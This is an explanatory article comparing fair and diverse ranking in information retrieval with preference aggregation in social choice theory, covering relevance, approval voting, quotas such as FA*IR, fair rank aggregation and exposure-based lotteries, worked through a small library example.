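# Fair and diverse ranking compared with representative preference aggregation

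## Ranking items and combining preferences: the basic terms

A ranking system puts items in order for the people who use it. Search engines order web pages, job sites order applicants, and news sites order the comments under an article. A preference aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one collective choice, such as a parliament or a list of finalists. Ranking belongs to information retrieval, a branch of computer science, and preference aggregation belongs to social choice theory, which economists, political scientists and computer scientists all study. Researchers in both fields object to one group taking all the top places, and some of their remedies are mathematically identical but have different names. Other remedies seem alike only because both fields describe their aims as "fair" and "representative", words that each have several meanings.

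A small example can explain most of the terms. Five users enter the same query in a library's search engine, and the library has three articles on the subject, a, b and c. Users 1, 2 and 3 would find a and b useful, while users 4 and 5 would find only c useful.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | yes | yes | no |
| User 2 | yes | yes | no |
| User 3 | yes | yes | no |
| User 4 | no | no | yes |
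| User 5 | no | no | yes |
| Share who find it useful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The search engine cannot tell the five apart, so it has to show all of them the same list.

### Relevance and attention

In information retrieval, the relevance of an item is the probability that a user who makes the query finds the item useful. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, read this probability as a share of people. If a job applicant has relevance 0.77, then 77% of the employers who make the query find that applicant relevant. In the library, articles a and b therefore have relevance 0.6, and c has 0.4. Each of the five people either finds c useful or does not, but the search engine does not know which of them is typing, so c's relevance is a fraction. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, describe relevance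 as the probability that the "average user" will judge the document relevant.

The usual way to turn relevance into a list is to follow the probability ranking principle, which puts items in decreasing order of relevance. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that certain assumptions justify the principle and that it fails without them. Reinman and colleagues still call it the theoretical underpinning of most retrieval methods. In the library example, it gives the order a, b, c if ties are broken alphabetically.

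Order matters because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. Researchers call this position bias, which Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, describes as a tendency to interact with higher-ranked items regardless of their relevance. A common model, which *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) adopts, assumes that the probability that a user examines an item depends only on its position, and is zero below some cut-off because the page doesn't show those items. Ma doubts that "bias" is the right word, because a user who knows that the system tries to put better items first, and that looking further takes time, may be rational to stop early. The two interpretations differ in what a researcher can infer from clicks, but in both, lower-ranked items get less attention.

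Evaluators commonly measure the loss by multiplying an item's value by a discount of 1/log₂(1 + position). The discount is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, define discounted cumulative gain (DCG) as the sum of the discounted values down to some position. The logarithm is a convention, and Singh and Joachims allow any decreasing function as the discount, including the measured fraction of users who look at each position. The same discounts also measure an item's exposure, which is the attention it can expect from its position.

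A real search engine does not have the table above, so it has to estimate relevance for queries and documents that nobody has judged. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that produces these estimates. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* that engineers describe each pair of query and document by a list of features, such as the number of matching words or the length of the document, attach a relevance label, and train a model to predict well on the labelled pairs. The training can take three forms. A pointwise method predicts the label of each document separately, here 0.6 for a and 0.4 for c. A pairwise method learns only that a belongs above c. A listwise method learns from the whole order at once. The standard measure of ranking quality is normalised DCG, which divides the DCG of a list by that of the best possible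 list.

The labels come from human judges or from users' behaviour, which depends on an item's position as well as its relevance. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) makes the usual assumption that a user clicks on an item only after examining it and finding it relevant. Suppose the probability that a user examines an item equals the discount for its position. Users then click on article a, in first place, in 60% of visits, and on article c, in third place, in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Judged by clicks alone, c would seem a third as relevant as a, when it is actually two thirds as relevant.

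### Ballots, profiles and committees

Voting theorists would call the three articles candidates and the five users voters. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) describes the model closest to the library. Each voter submits an approval ballot, which is the set of candidates the voter approves. The set can be any size and has no order. The list of all the ballots is the profile, and the body of the table above is an example. A voting rule takes the profile and a number k and selects a committee of k candidates.

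Approval ballots require little from voters, so they record limited information. A voter cannot indicate that two candidates would work well only together, and a missing approval does not show whether the voter opposes the candidate or is indifferent. Yes-or-no relevance judgments have the same limitations.

A ranking orders items, while a committee is an unordered set of them. The first r items of a ranking, for any r, are called a prefix. A prefix is a committee of size r if we ignore its order, so any standard for committees can also be applied to the top of a ranking.

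The simplest voting rule for approval ballots is approval voting, which selects the k candidates with the most approvals. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) also uses it as a ranking rule, listing all candidates from most to least approved.

### Why sorting by relevance is approval voting

Sorting by relevance and approval voting produce the same list. The derivation has two steps, and Singh and Joachims supply the first of them.

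Let v(j) be the attention that an item receives at position j, where v falls as j grows. A user's utility from a ranking is the sum of v over the positions of the items that this user finds useful. Averaging over the n users and collecting the terms item by item gives

average utility = sum over all items d of v(position of d) × p(d),

where p(d) is the share of users who find d useful, in other words its relevance. Now take any ranking in which a less relevant item stands directly above a more relevant one, and swap the two. The sum grows by the difference in attention times the difference in relevance, and both differences are positive. A ranking that no such swap can improve is one in decreasing order of relevance. This is the probability ranking principle, and it holds for every decreasing v, so the choice of a logarithm makes no difference to it.

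The second step only changes the wording. If "finds useful" means "approves", p(d) is the number of approvals of d divided by n. Dividing every count by the same n doesn't change the order, so the list is the same as the one approval voting gives. The same holds for a social network that sorts posts by likes. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that an engagement score that counts the users who approve a comment is what voting theorists call the utilitarian score.

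The identity holds only if usefulness is yes-or-no and each person counts once. With graded judgments, the sum adds up ratings instead of approvals. In a search log, someone who makes the query ten times counts as ten people, as in an election with weighted votes. The electorate also depends on what information the system has about users. Singh and Joachims treat personal features as part of the query, so the voters are only those users whom the system cannot distinguish. With perfect personalisation, each list would have one voter and there would be no collective choice to make.

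Both procedures therefore maximise the utility of the average user, which can leave a minority poorly served. In the library, the order a, b, c gives users 1 to 3 a utility of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 each and users 4 and 5 a utility of 0.5 each, for an average of 1.18. The order a, c, b gives the first three 1.5 each and the other two 0.63 each, which lowers the average to 1.15. The second order would still score 98% on normalised DCG, but a system that maximises the average will never choose it over the first. If the screen has room for only two articles, the optimal list contains nothing relevant to users 4 and 5.

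Apart from the discount for position, the formula counts a second useful article for user 1 the same as a first useful article for user 4. Robertson identified this difficulty in 1977, noting that the principle considers each document independently of the rest. In this example, p(b) does not account for the fact that everyone who wants b already has a.

The effect grows with the number of similar items. In an example from *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013), nine documents each suit the same two thirds of users, and a tenth document suits the remaining third. The principle ranks the tenth document last, although putting it second would give every user a suitable document in the first two results. Skowron and colleagues describe a case with 300 alternatives. Half the population approves of the first hundred, another 30% approves of the second hundred, and the remaining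 20% approves of the third. Approval voting puts the first hundred in the top hundred places, so half the population approves of nothing there. They also give the example of a search for "Armstrong", where a majority looking for the astronaut Neil would push the cyclist Lance and the musician Louis off the first page.

Choosing a and b is not necessarily unfair to users 4 and 5. If the five users were judges picking the two strongest finalists in a competition, a and b would be a natural choice. Justified representation, a requirement from voting theory, entitles a group to influence one of k places only if the group has at least n/k members. With five users and two places, n/k is 2.5, so a group of two falls just short. In the larger examples, the neglected groups are well above this threshold.

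### Three questions inside the word "fair"

Both the people who read a ranking and those who appear in it may complain that it is unfair. Pitoura and colleagues call these the consumer side and the producer side. Singh and Joachims argue for the producers, because applicants, landlords and writers depend on exposure to get interviews, tenants and readers. They therefore constrain how a ranking may divide exposure. They distinguish this from diversifying a list, which still aims only at the user's utility. In the library example, meeting one kind of claim does not necessarily meet the other. Suppose b is the work of a new author and a is the work of an established one. Swapping a and b raises the new author's exposure from 0.63 to 1 and changes nothing for any reader. Swapping b and c instead helps users 4 and 5 but cuts the new author's exposure to 0.5.

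Even consumer-side fairness covers two different problems. Pitoura and colleagues ask, for example, whether men and women looking for work receive similar recommendations, which means comparing different users' lists. A voting theorist asks how a single list should treat all the people who must share it.

Most work on fair ranking defines groups by protected attributes such as gender, race or age, and so needs a label for every item or person. Revel and colleagues instead use approvals, and count any set of users as a group if they all approve at least one comment in common. In the library example, users 4 and 5 form a group because both want c, regardless of their age and gender. Two people of the same age who want different articles have no joint claim.

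The table lists every preference of every user, but data this complete are rare in practice. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes online platforms where participants propose far more ideas than any of them could read, so each entry in the table of approvals can be "yes", "no" or "unknown". *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) accounts for incomplete data in its theory by basing decisions on a random sample of individual-issue pairs.

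Missing data can change the result even when the rule stays the same. If the librarian asks three of the five users, drawn at random, there are ten possible samples. Seven give the order a, b, c. The other three include both user 4 and user 5, and put c first. One of the seven consists of users 1, 2 and 3, so it contains no evidence that anyone wanted c. A guarantee for minorities would not help in that case, because it can protect only groups that appear in the data.

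### Representative outcomes and representative samples

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) finds that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate to a population, or inclusive of all its parts, among other things. For ranking and voting, the most important distinction is what the word describes.

A representative sample is used to draw conclusions about a whole population. Chasalow and Levy trace the idea to the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part could serve as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. By his definition, a survey may deliberately include more members of a small group than its share of the population, as long as the statistician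 knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. An exact miniature may be worse for some purposes, because it contains little data about small groups and a model may predict badly for them as a result.

A representative outcome gives groups of voters their due share, though people can disagree about what that share is. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 100 voters and a three-member committee. Sixty-six voters approve the same three candidates, 33 others approve only a fourth, and the last voter approves only a fifth. Approval voting elects the first three candidates, which leaves 34 voters with no one they approve. Electing one candidate from each group gives every voter someone they approve, but it gives a single voter a third of the seats. Electing two candidates from the largest group and one from the middle group is nearly proportional, but it leaves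 one voter unrepresented. Lackner and Skowron call all three committees sensible.

The two meanings have been conflated in public before. Chasalow and Levy recount how George Gallup promoted opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as sampling referenda that would restore the voice of the common man. The polls were meant to mirror the population, but they gave respondents no power over how businesses, newspapers and parties used the answers. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone".

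In the library example, each kind of representativeness occurs without the other. A count of all five users represents them as accurately as any sample could, but approval voting on it fills a two-article screen with a and b, leaving two users with nothing they want. A sample of users 1, 4 and 5 overstates the demand for c, yet approval voting on it ranks c first and a second, which gives all five users something they want.

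## Quotas for groups of items in the top positions

Sorting by relevance can fill the top of a list with items of one kind, such as articles from one publisher or job applicants of one gender. A quota prevents this by setting a maximum or minimum number of items from each group near the top. The groups come from labels assigned to the items beforehand.

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, gave quotas for rankings a general form. Whoever sets the quota chooses a lower bound L(r, g) and an upper bound U(r, g) for every group g and every prefix length r. A ranking meets the quota if, for every g and every r,

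L(r, g) ≤ number of items from g among the first r ≤ U(r, g).

The bounds cover every prefix because users stop reading at different points. In January 2017, a search for economists on the job platform XING returned 27% women in the first 40 results but only 10% in the first ten (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017, *FA\*IR*). A quota on the first 40 alone would not have addressed this difference.

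Usually many rankings meet a quota, and the task is to find the most valuable one. Celis and colleagues let an item's value depend on its position in any way, as long as moving to a higher position adds at least as much value for a better item as for a worse one. Relevance multiplied by the position discount has this property.

### Disjoint and overlapping groups

If every item belongs to exactly one group, the best ranking is easy to find. Swapping two items from the same group changes none of the counts, so each group's items should appear in order of relevance. The only remaining choice is which group gets each position. When the quota has only upper bounds, one can fill the positions from the top, giving each to the most relevant remaining item whose group still has room.

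Suppose four men have relevance 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, two women have 0.65 and 0.5, and neither gender may hold more than half of any prefix of the ranking, rounded up. The procedure places the man with 0.9, the woman with 0.65, the man with 0.8 and the woman with 0.5, in that order. Sorting by relevance would put only one woman in the top four, in fourth place. The quota lowers the discounted cumulative gain of these four places by about 5%.

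The proof is an exchange argument like the one for sorting by relevance. At the first position where the procedure's ranking differs from another ranking that meets the caps, the procedure placed x, the most relevant item that fitted. The other ranking places x further down or omits it, so swapping x with the item at that position cannot lower the value. The swap also respects the caps, provided they never shrink as the prefix grows, because x's group had room at that position and the other ranking places no more items from that group before x. Repeated swaps turn the other ranking into the procedure's ranking without lowering the value.

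Lower bounds complicate the argument because the item that moves down may belong to a group that needs the place to meet its minimum. This problem doesn't arise with two groups, since a minimum for one sets a maximum for the other. For more groups, Celis and colleagues turn the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, the standard problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each group is a chain of links in the network, and the capacity of each link is the group's cap for one prefix. One unit of flow represents one item, which leaves the chain at the position it will occupy. A large bonus for filling the reserved places enforces the lower bounds. The running time grows only moderately with the number of items.

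The problem is harder when an item can have several labels. Suppose a news site has two places and may show at most one article per publisher and one per topic. Article x comes from publisher P and covers the election. Article y also comes from P but covers trade, while article z comes from publisher Q and covers the election. If x is the most relevant, the procedure puts it first and then cannot fill the second place, because y has the same publisher and z has the same topic. The only way to fill both places is to show y and z.

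When items can have three or more labels, even deciding whether any ranking meets the quota is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Celis and colleagues prove this by translating a problem known to be hard into the ranking problem. The known problem is to choose a certain number of triples from a collection so that no two share an element. Each triple becomes an item, each element becomes a label, and every label gets a cap of one. They left the case of two labels per item open.

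If the labels occur in only a few combinations, such as two genders times two levels of seniority, an exact algorithm can find the best ranking by recording how many items of each combination it has used so far. If every position has enough suitable items, a fast algorithm obtains at least a fifth of the best possible value for items with three labels, but it may exceed the caps by a factor of two. Celis and colleagues point out that such a violation can leave a quota with no effect, because doubling a cap of half the places allows one group to take them all.

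### A quota as a statistical test

Celis and colleagues take the bounds as given, while Zehlike and colleagues derive them from a single number p, the minimum share of places that a protected group should have. A protected group is one that a law or a voluntary commitment shields from discrimination. Their examples of target shares include a Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts, and a 12% goal for workers with disabilities in US federal agencies.

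A strict quota would require protected items to make up at least a share p of every prefix, but even an impartial process will often fall short of this. Suppose someone fills ten positions by flipping a fair coin for each, placing the best remaining protected item on heads and the best remaining other item on tails. In 38% of cases, the list will contain fewer than the five protected items that p = 0.5 requires.

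Zehlike and colleagues reject a prefix, the first r positions of a ranking, only if it contains improbably few protected items. Let F(c; r, p) be the probability that r independent draws yield at most c protected items, when each draw has probability p of yielding one. A prefix with c protected items passes if F(c; r, p) is greater than a chosen significance level. With p = 0.5 and a level of 0.1, the first three positions may all go to unprotected items, because this happens by chance with probability 0.125. The probability of four in a row is 0.0625, so the first four positions must include at least one protected item.

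| Prefix length | Highest count that fails | Probability of that count or fewer | Minimum to pass | Half of the positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 6.3% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 9.0% | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.5% | 3 | 5 |

With p = 0.5, the first ten positions need at least three protected items, whereas strict proportionality would require five. With p = 0.4, the minimum is one in the first five positions and two in the first nine. The XING results for economists had a woman in first place followed by nine men, so they fail. The results for market research analysts had only two men in the first ten. If men are the protected group, these results pass with p = 0.4 but fail with p = 0.5.

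These minimums are still slightly too strict for a whole list, because each test gives the list another chance to fail. A ten-place list generated by fair coin flips fails at least one test about 13% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the significance level of each test until the whole list has a 10% chance of a false alarm. For p = 0.5, the corrected significance level is 0.031 for a list of 40, 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. In a list of 100, the first protected item is then required by position six instead of four.

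Once the minimums are known, the ranking algorithm, FA*IR, puts the protected items and the others in separate queues, each in order of score. If the next position needs a protected item to reach the minimum, the highest-scoring one goes there. Otherwise, the position goes to the highest-scoring item from either queue. The resulting ranking departs from score order as little as the quota permits, and anyone ranked below a less qualified candidate is easy to identify. *FairSearch* (2019) later offered the method as a tool that re-orders the results of a trained ranking model.

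Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. A job site could put exactly three women in the first ten places of every search, and each list would pass at p = 0.5 before the correction. After 100 searches, women would have had 300 of 1,000 places, whereas coin flips would almost never give them fewer than 450. The re-ranking algorithm can cause this pattern, because it places lower-scoring protected candidates only where the minimum requires them. The test also checks only for too few protected items, so a list made up entirely of them passes.

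### The same quota on a ranking from voters

The order of the items can come from voters instead of a relevance model. In rank aggregation, each voter ranks all the items, and the aim is to find a consensus ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. A common measure of distance is Kendall tau, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Fair rank aggregation adds a quota. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which each group has a lower and an upper share. A group must have at least its lower share of the places in a prefix, rounded down (minority protection), and at most its upper share, rounded up (restricted dominance). Together these conditions are called proportionate fairness, a special case of the bounds L(r, g) and U(r, g) above. The quota may apply to a single prefix, to every prefix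 from some length onwards, or, in block fairness, only to prefixes whose length makes the shares whole numbers.

Suppose three of the five library users rank the articles a, b, c and the other two rank them c, a, b. The consensus is a, b, c. It matches the first three users' rankings and disagrees with each of the other two on the order of two pairs, for a total distance of 4. Now suppose that only c is by a woman and that the first two places must include a woman's article. The best ranking that meets the quota is a, c, b, with a total distance of 5. The two users who prefer c benefit, but only because their favourite happens to be by a woman. If b were the woman's article instead, a, b, c would already meet the quota and the consensus would not change.

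Finding the best consensus is hard in general, so researchers look for approximations. A 3-approximation, for example, always meets the quota, and its total distance from the voters' rankings is at most three times the minimum possible under the quota.

A simple method achieves this factor. For each voter, find the ranking closest to that voter's own that meets the quota, and among these rankings pick the one with the smallest total distance to all voters. To see why the factor is three, let s be the best ranking that meets the quota, and let T be its total distance to the n voters. The voter nearest to s, whose ranking is v, is at most T/n away from it. Let w be the ranking closest to v that meets the quota. Since s also meets the quota, w is no further from v than s is, and so the triangle inequality gives

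distance(w, s) ≤ distance(w, v) + distance(v, s) ≤ 2T/n.

Any voter's distance to w is at most their distance to s plus 2T/n. Adding this up over all n voters gives at most T + n × 2T/n = 3T. The method tries every voter, so the one nearest to s does not have to be identified in advance.

The argument applies to any quota for which one can find the closest ranking that meets it. Chakraborty and colleagues give a fast exact algorithm for finding this ranking under the Kendall tau distance, including for block fairness. An earlier version of their paper claimed a stronger notion of fairness, but some of its technical claims were wrong.

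In *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2025) object that the general method's result stays close to a single voter's ranking. Their own two-stage method, for a quota on only the top k positions, lowers the approximation factor to just over 2.

The first stage chooses the top k items. For each item, it adds up the shares of voters who put each of the other items ahead of it. This sum is the item's average position minus one, so sorting by it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position. Each group's best items by this measure fill its minimum number of places. The best remaining items then fill the other places, as far as each group's maximum allows. The second stage orders the top items and the rest separately, using an existing algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum when there is no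 quota.

The factor follows from splitting the disagreements with voters into two kinds. Some concern a top item and a lower one, and the first stage makes these as few as the quota permits, so there are at most T. The others concern two items in the same part of the list. The ranking s has at most T disagreements on these pairs, so the second stage produces barely more than T. The total is therefore barely above 2T. The paper also gives a method with a factor of 2.881 for any notion of fairness, as long as one can compute the closest fair ranking.

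Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) obtain stronger results in *Fairness in Aggregation* with another measure, the Spearman footrule distance, which adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings. Under this measure, the distance an item adds depends only on its own position, not on where the other items go. The problem then resembles the one that Celis and colleagues studied, except that there is no common order of quality for a greedy procedure to follow, because an item that most voters rank fifth fits best in fifth place.

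The 2026 paper writes the problem as a linear programme, which allows an item to be split between positions. Researchers usually have to round such fractions, which can break a quota. The paper proves that rounding is unnecessary if the output is a list of k items and the quota applies to all k places, because an optimal solution without fractions always exists. This gives the first exact algorithm for the problem. The proof does not extend to lists that continue beyond the places the quota covers. Celis and colleagues had already shown that the set of permitted solutions can then have fractional corners, using an example with four items and a cap on the first two places. For full rankings, the 2026 paper gives an algorithm with an approximation factor of 2.

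| Distance | Output and quota | Earlier factor | Current factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | Full ranking, quota on the first k places | 3 | just over 2 (2025) |
| Kendall tau | Full ranking, any fairness notion with a computable closest fair ranking | 3 | 2.881 (2025) |
| Spearman footrule | Full ranking, quota on the first k places | 3 | 2 (2026) |
| Spearman footrule | List of k items, quota on all k places | none | exact (2026) |

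In experiments on real data, the 2025 and 2026 methods usually came much closer to the optimum than these factors suggest. However, the strongest results cover only one prefix, so a list that must have three women in the first ten places may still put them eighth, ninth and tenth.

Some applications allow ties, for example when universities are sorted into tiers. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs*, set minimum and maximum shares for each group in the first tier, in the first two tiers together, and so on. They solve the problem exactly by integer programming, which can be slow on large inputs.

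### Committees with quotas on attributes

A committee has no order, so a quota has to hold only for the committee as a whole. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a research meeting on AI and economics. If the organisers invited the people with the most influential papers, they would probably end up with a very homogeneous group of well-known AI professors. The organisers might therefore require that at least 30% of the guests be junior researchers and at least 40% be women, and choose the highest-scoring committee that meets both conditions. The scores can come from voters, for example by counting approvals.

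How hard it is to choose a committee that meets the quotas depends on the structure of the labels. Gender and seniority, for example, are two sets of labels, and each candidate has at most one label from each set. If a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores and the quotas are minimums and maximums, there are efficient algorithms for one or two such sets. With three, it is NP-hard even to tell whether a suitable committee exists, for much the same reason as in rankings. More unusual conditions, such as requiring an even number of junior members, can make the problem hard with only two sets. When there are only a few labels in total, the problem with minimums and maximums remains manageable.

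Adding up scores has the weakness described earlier for approval voting. Some voting rules instead give diminishing returns, so each further representative of the same voter adds less. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only each voter's favourite member of the committee. Finding the best committee under this rule is NP-hard even without quotas, and for scores with diminishing returns in general, the best an efficient algorithm can guarantee is about 63% of the maximum. In *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017) achieve the same guarantee even with quotas on disjoint groups.

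Quotas can still lower the score itself. Bredereck and colleagues define the price of diversity as the best score without a quota divided by the best score with it. They prove that it is at most 2 when a committee must have equal numbers from two groups and the score has constant or diminishing returns. Suppose the best committee of ten without a quota has eight men and two women. To meet the quota, we can keep both women and the five men who score highest as a set, and replace the other three men with women. The three men removed cannot score more than the five who stay, so the seven remaining members retain at least half of the original score, and adding three women cannot reduce it. More restrictive quotas have no such limit, because they may force the election of candidates whom nobody supports.

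### Diversity indices instead of fixed quotas

With many labels, it is hard to choose quotas that are meaningful and possible to meet, and hard to predict how they will affect voters. In *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections*, Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2026) propose setting a minimum score and finding the most diverse committee that reaches it, instead of maximising the score under a quota. Another version of their model guarantees each voter a minimum number of committee members they approve of.

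They measure diversity with indices, most of which come from ecology, where they describe the mix of species in a habitat. Richness counts the labels that occur at all. The Simpson index uses the probability that two random draws from the committee have the same label, so a lower probability means more diversity. Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict the label of a random member. Böhm and colleagues add a lexicographic index, which first maximises the number of labels that occur at least once, then the number that occur at least twice, and so on. They compare three ways to divide ten seats among health, education and sport projects:

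| Seats per label | Richness | Probability of the same label | Shannon entropy | Place by lexicographic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 1st |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 2nd |
| 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 3rd |

All four indices rank the even division first or joint first, but they order the other two differently. Richness and the lexicographic index rank 8, 1, 1 higher because no label is missing, while the Simpson index and Shannon entropy rank 5, 5, 0 higher because it is more balanced. The choice of index therefore depends on whether including every label matters more than balance. This choice matters less for small committees, because the Simpson, Shannon and lexicographic indices always rank committees of up to five seats in the same order.

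In experiments, accepting a score 10% below the maximum brought committees 12 to 19 percentage points closer, on average, to the greatest possible diversity. In some cases, even accepting half the maximum score was not enough to reach the greatest possible diversity. The computation is efficient if the score is the number of approvals, but NP-hard if the committee must include a minimum number of members approved by each voter.

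An index avoids impossible quotas, because among the committees that reach the minimum score there is always a most diverse one, but it cannot replace a quota that protects a particular group. All four indices depend only on how often the labels occur, so eight men and two women are as diverse as eight women and two men. The indices also ignore a group's share of the population. If 90% of residents live in a city and 10% in the countryside, a committee of ten is still most diverse under the Simpson index when it has five members from each.

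### Checking a quota without the voters

Whether a list meets a quota depends only on the list and the items' group labels. An auditor can count the women in the first ten results without seeing any ballots or clicks, so quotas are practical where preferences are private or unknown, provided that the labels are correct. But counting places does not measure exposure or show whether voters got anything they wanted.

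Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, warns that rules based on candidates' attributes alone can systematically under-represent smaller groups of voters. Even when candidates and voters have the same attributes, having a woman on a committee is different from having a member whom women prefer. Relia's model therefore sets separate requirements for each.

The library example shows that either requirement can hold without the other. Suppose men wrote articles a and c, a woman wrote b, and the two places on the screen must include one article by a man and one by a woman. Showing a and b meets the quota but leaves users 4 and 5 with nothing they want. Showing a and c gives all five users something useful but breaks the quota. If users 4 and 5 changed their minds and wanted b, then a and b would suit everyone, but the quota check would give the same result.

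## Dividing exposure among groups of items

A quota on the first ten places treats first and tenth place the same, although first place gets more than three times the attention under the usual discount for lower positions. A ranking system can account for this difference by adding up the exposure each group receives and controlling how the groups share it.

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance gives the men the first three places. Their mean exposure is (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/3 = 0.71, while the women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3 = 0.39. The women are on average 4% less relevant but get 45% less exposure. Singh and Joachims report a 30% gap in exposure, but their own discount gives the larger figure, whatever the base of the logarithm. Their 30%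 is close to the gap between the women's mean exposure and the mean for all six applicants, which is 29%.

No single ranking can give the two groups equal exposure. The most even division puts one group in places 1, 5 and 6 and the other in places 2, 3 and 4, which gives them mean exposures of 0.58 and 0.52. To equalise exposure, the job site has to show different rankings to different employers.

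### From a lottery to a linear programme and back

Singh and Joachims therefore use a lottery, which gives each ranking a probability and draws one whenever an employer makes the query. Six applicants have 720 possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion, so an algorithm cannot consider them one by one. Fortunately, expected exposure depends only on P(i, j), the probability that applicant i lands in position j. With v(j) again standing for the attention at position j,

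exposure of i = sum over all positions j of P(i, j) × v(j).

For six applicants, these probabilities form a table of 36 numbers. Each row adds up to 1 because every applicant lands somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one applicant. Mathematicians call such a table a doubly stochastic matrix. With u(i) for the relevance of applicant i, the task is to choose the table that maximises

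expected discounted gain = sum over all i and j of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j),

subject to the row and column sums and a fairness condition. Everything here is linear in P(i, j), so this is a linear programme, and standard algorithms solve it efficiently.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but the site has to display a ranking. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition turns any doubly stochastic matrix, such as this table, into a lottery over rankings. The procedure finds a ranking whose six cells in the table all have positive probability, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of the six, subtracts that weight from each of them, and repeats until every cell is zero. Each round reduces at least one more cell to zero, so the procedure ends. Until then, every applicant and every position has the same total probability left, so any k applicants have positive probability in at least k positions.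 By Hall's theorem, this guarantees that each round can find a suitable ranking. The lottery needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N applicants, which is 26 for six.

### Equal exposure or exposure by merit

Let the exposure of a group be the mean exposure of its members, and its merit their mean relevance. Singh and Joachims formulate two main conditions:

equal exposure: exposure(men) = exposure(women)

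exposure by merit: exposure(men) / merit(men) = exposure(women) / merit(women)

Merit is 0.79 for the men and 0.76 for the women, so exposure in proportion to merit is about 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. Each of the following lotteries meets one of the two conditions.

| Lottery | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Loss of discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | none |
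| All men first or all women first, with equal odds | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56% |
| Alternate men and women, starting with either at equal odds | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43% |
| Alternate, starting with a man 57% of the time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40% |

The two alternating lotteries are optimal for their conditions. To see why, suppose we add 0.03 to each woman's relevance. The best woman then ties with the best man at 0.80, the next two tie at 0.79, and the last two tie at 0.78. With this bonus, every ranking that keeps these pairs together is equally good, and the fairness condition determines the odds of breaking each tie either way. In Singh and Joachims' calculation, which used slightly different relevance values, equal exposure lowered the gain by 0.42%.

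The loss in gain is small because the applicants are so similar in relevance. If the men had relevance 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would produce the same lottery but lower the gain by 21%. Exposure by merit would be impossible, because it would require giving the men 40 times the women's exposure, but the last three places together always get more than half as much attention as the first three. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) relaxes the condition for this reason. The group with more merit cannot get more exposure per unit of merit than the other group, but it can get less. Sorting by relevance then meets the condition in the extreme case but still violates it in the original one.

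Both conditions compare group averages, so neither prevents large differences within a group. In the alternating lottery with equal odds, the most relevant man has an exposure of 0.82 and the third most relevant man 0.37. That gap is proportionally larger than the original gap between men and women, although the two men differ in relevance by only 0.02.

### Fair on average, lopsided in each list

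Voting theory also includes lotteries. The simplest, random dictatorship, draws one voter at random and follows that voter's ballot. If every voter approves exactly one item and people look only at first place, random dictatorship gives items exposure in proportion to their relevance, because an item that 40% of voters approve has a 40% chance of coming first.

The two procedures give different results when voters approve several items, because exposure by merit is proportional to the merit of each item rather than the size of the group that wants it. In the library example, users 4 and 5 are 40% of the electorate, so random dictatorship puts their article c first in 40% of draws. But the three articles have relevance 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so dividing first place in proportion to relevance gives c only 0.4/1.6, or 25%. Each additional article that suits users 1 to 3 would reduce c's share further,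 even though just as many people would still want c.

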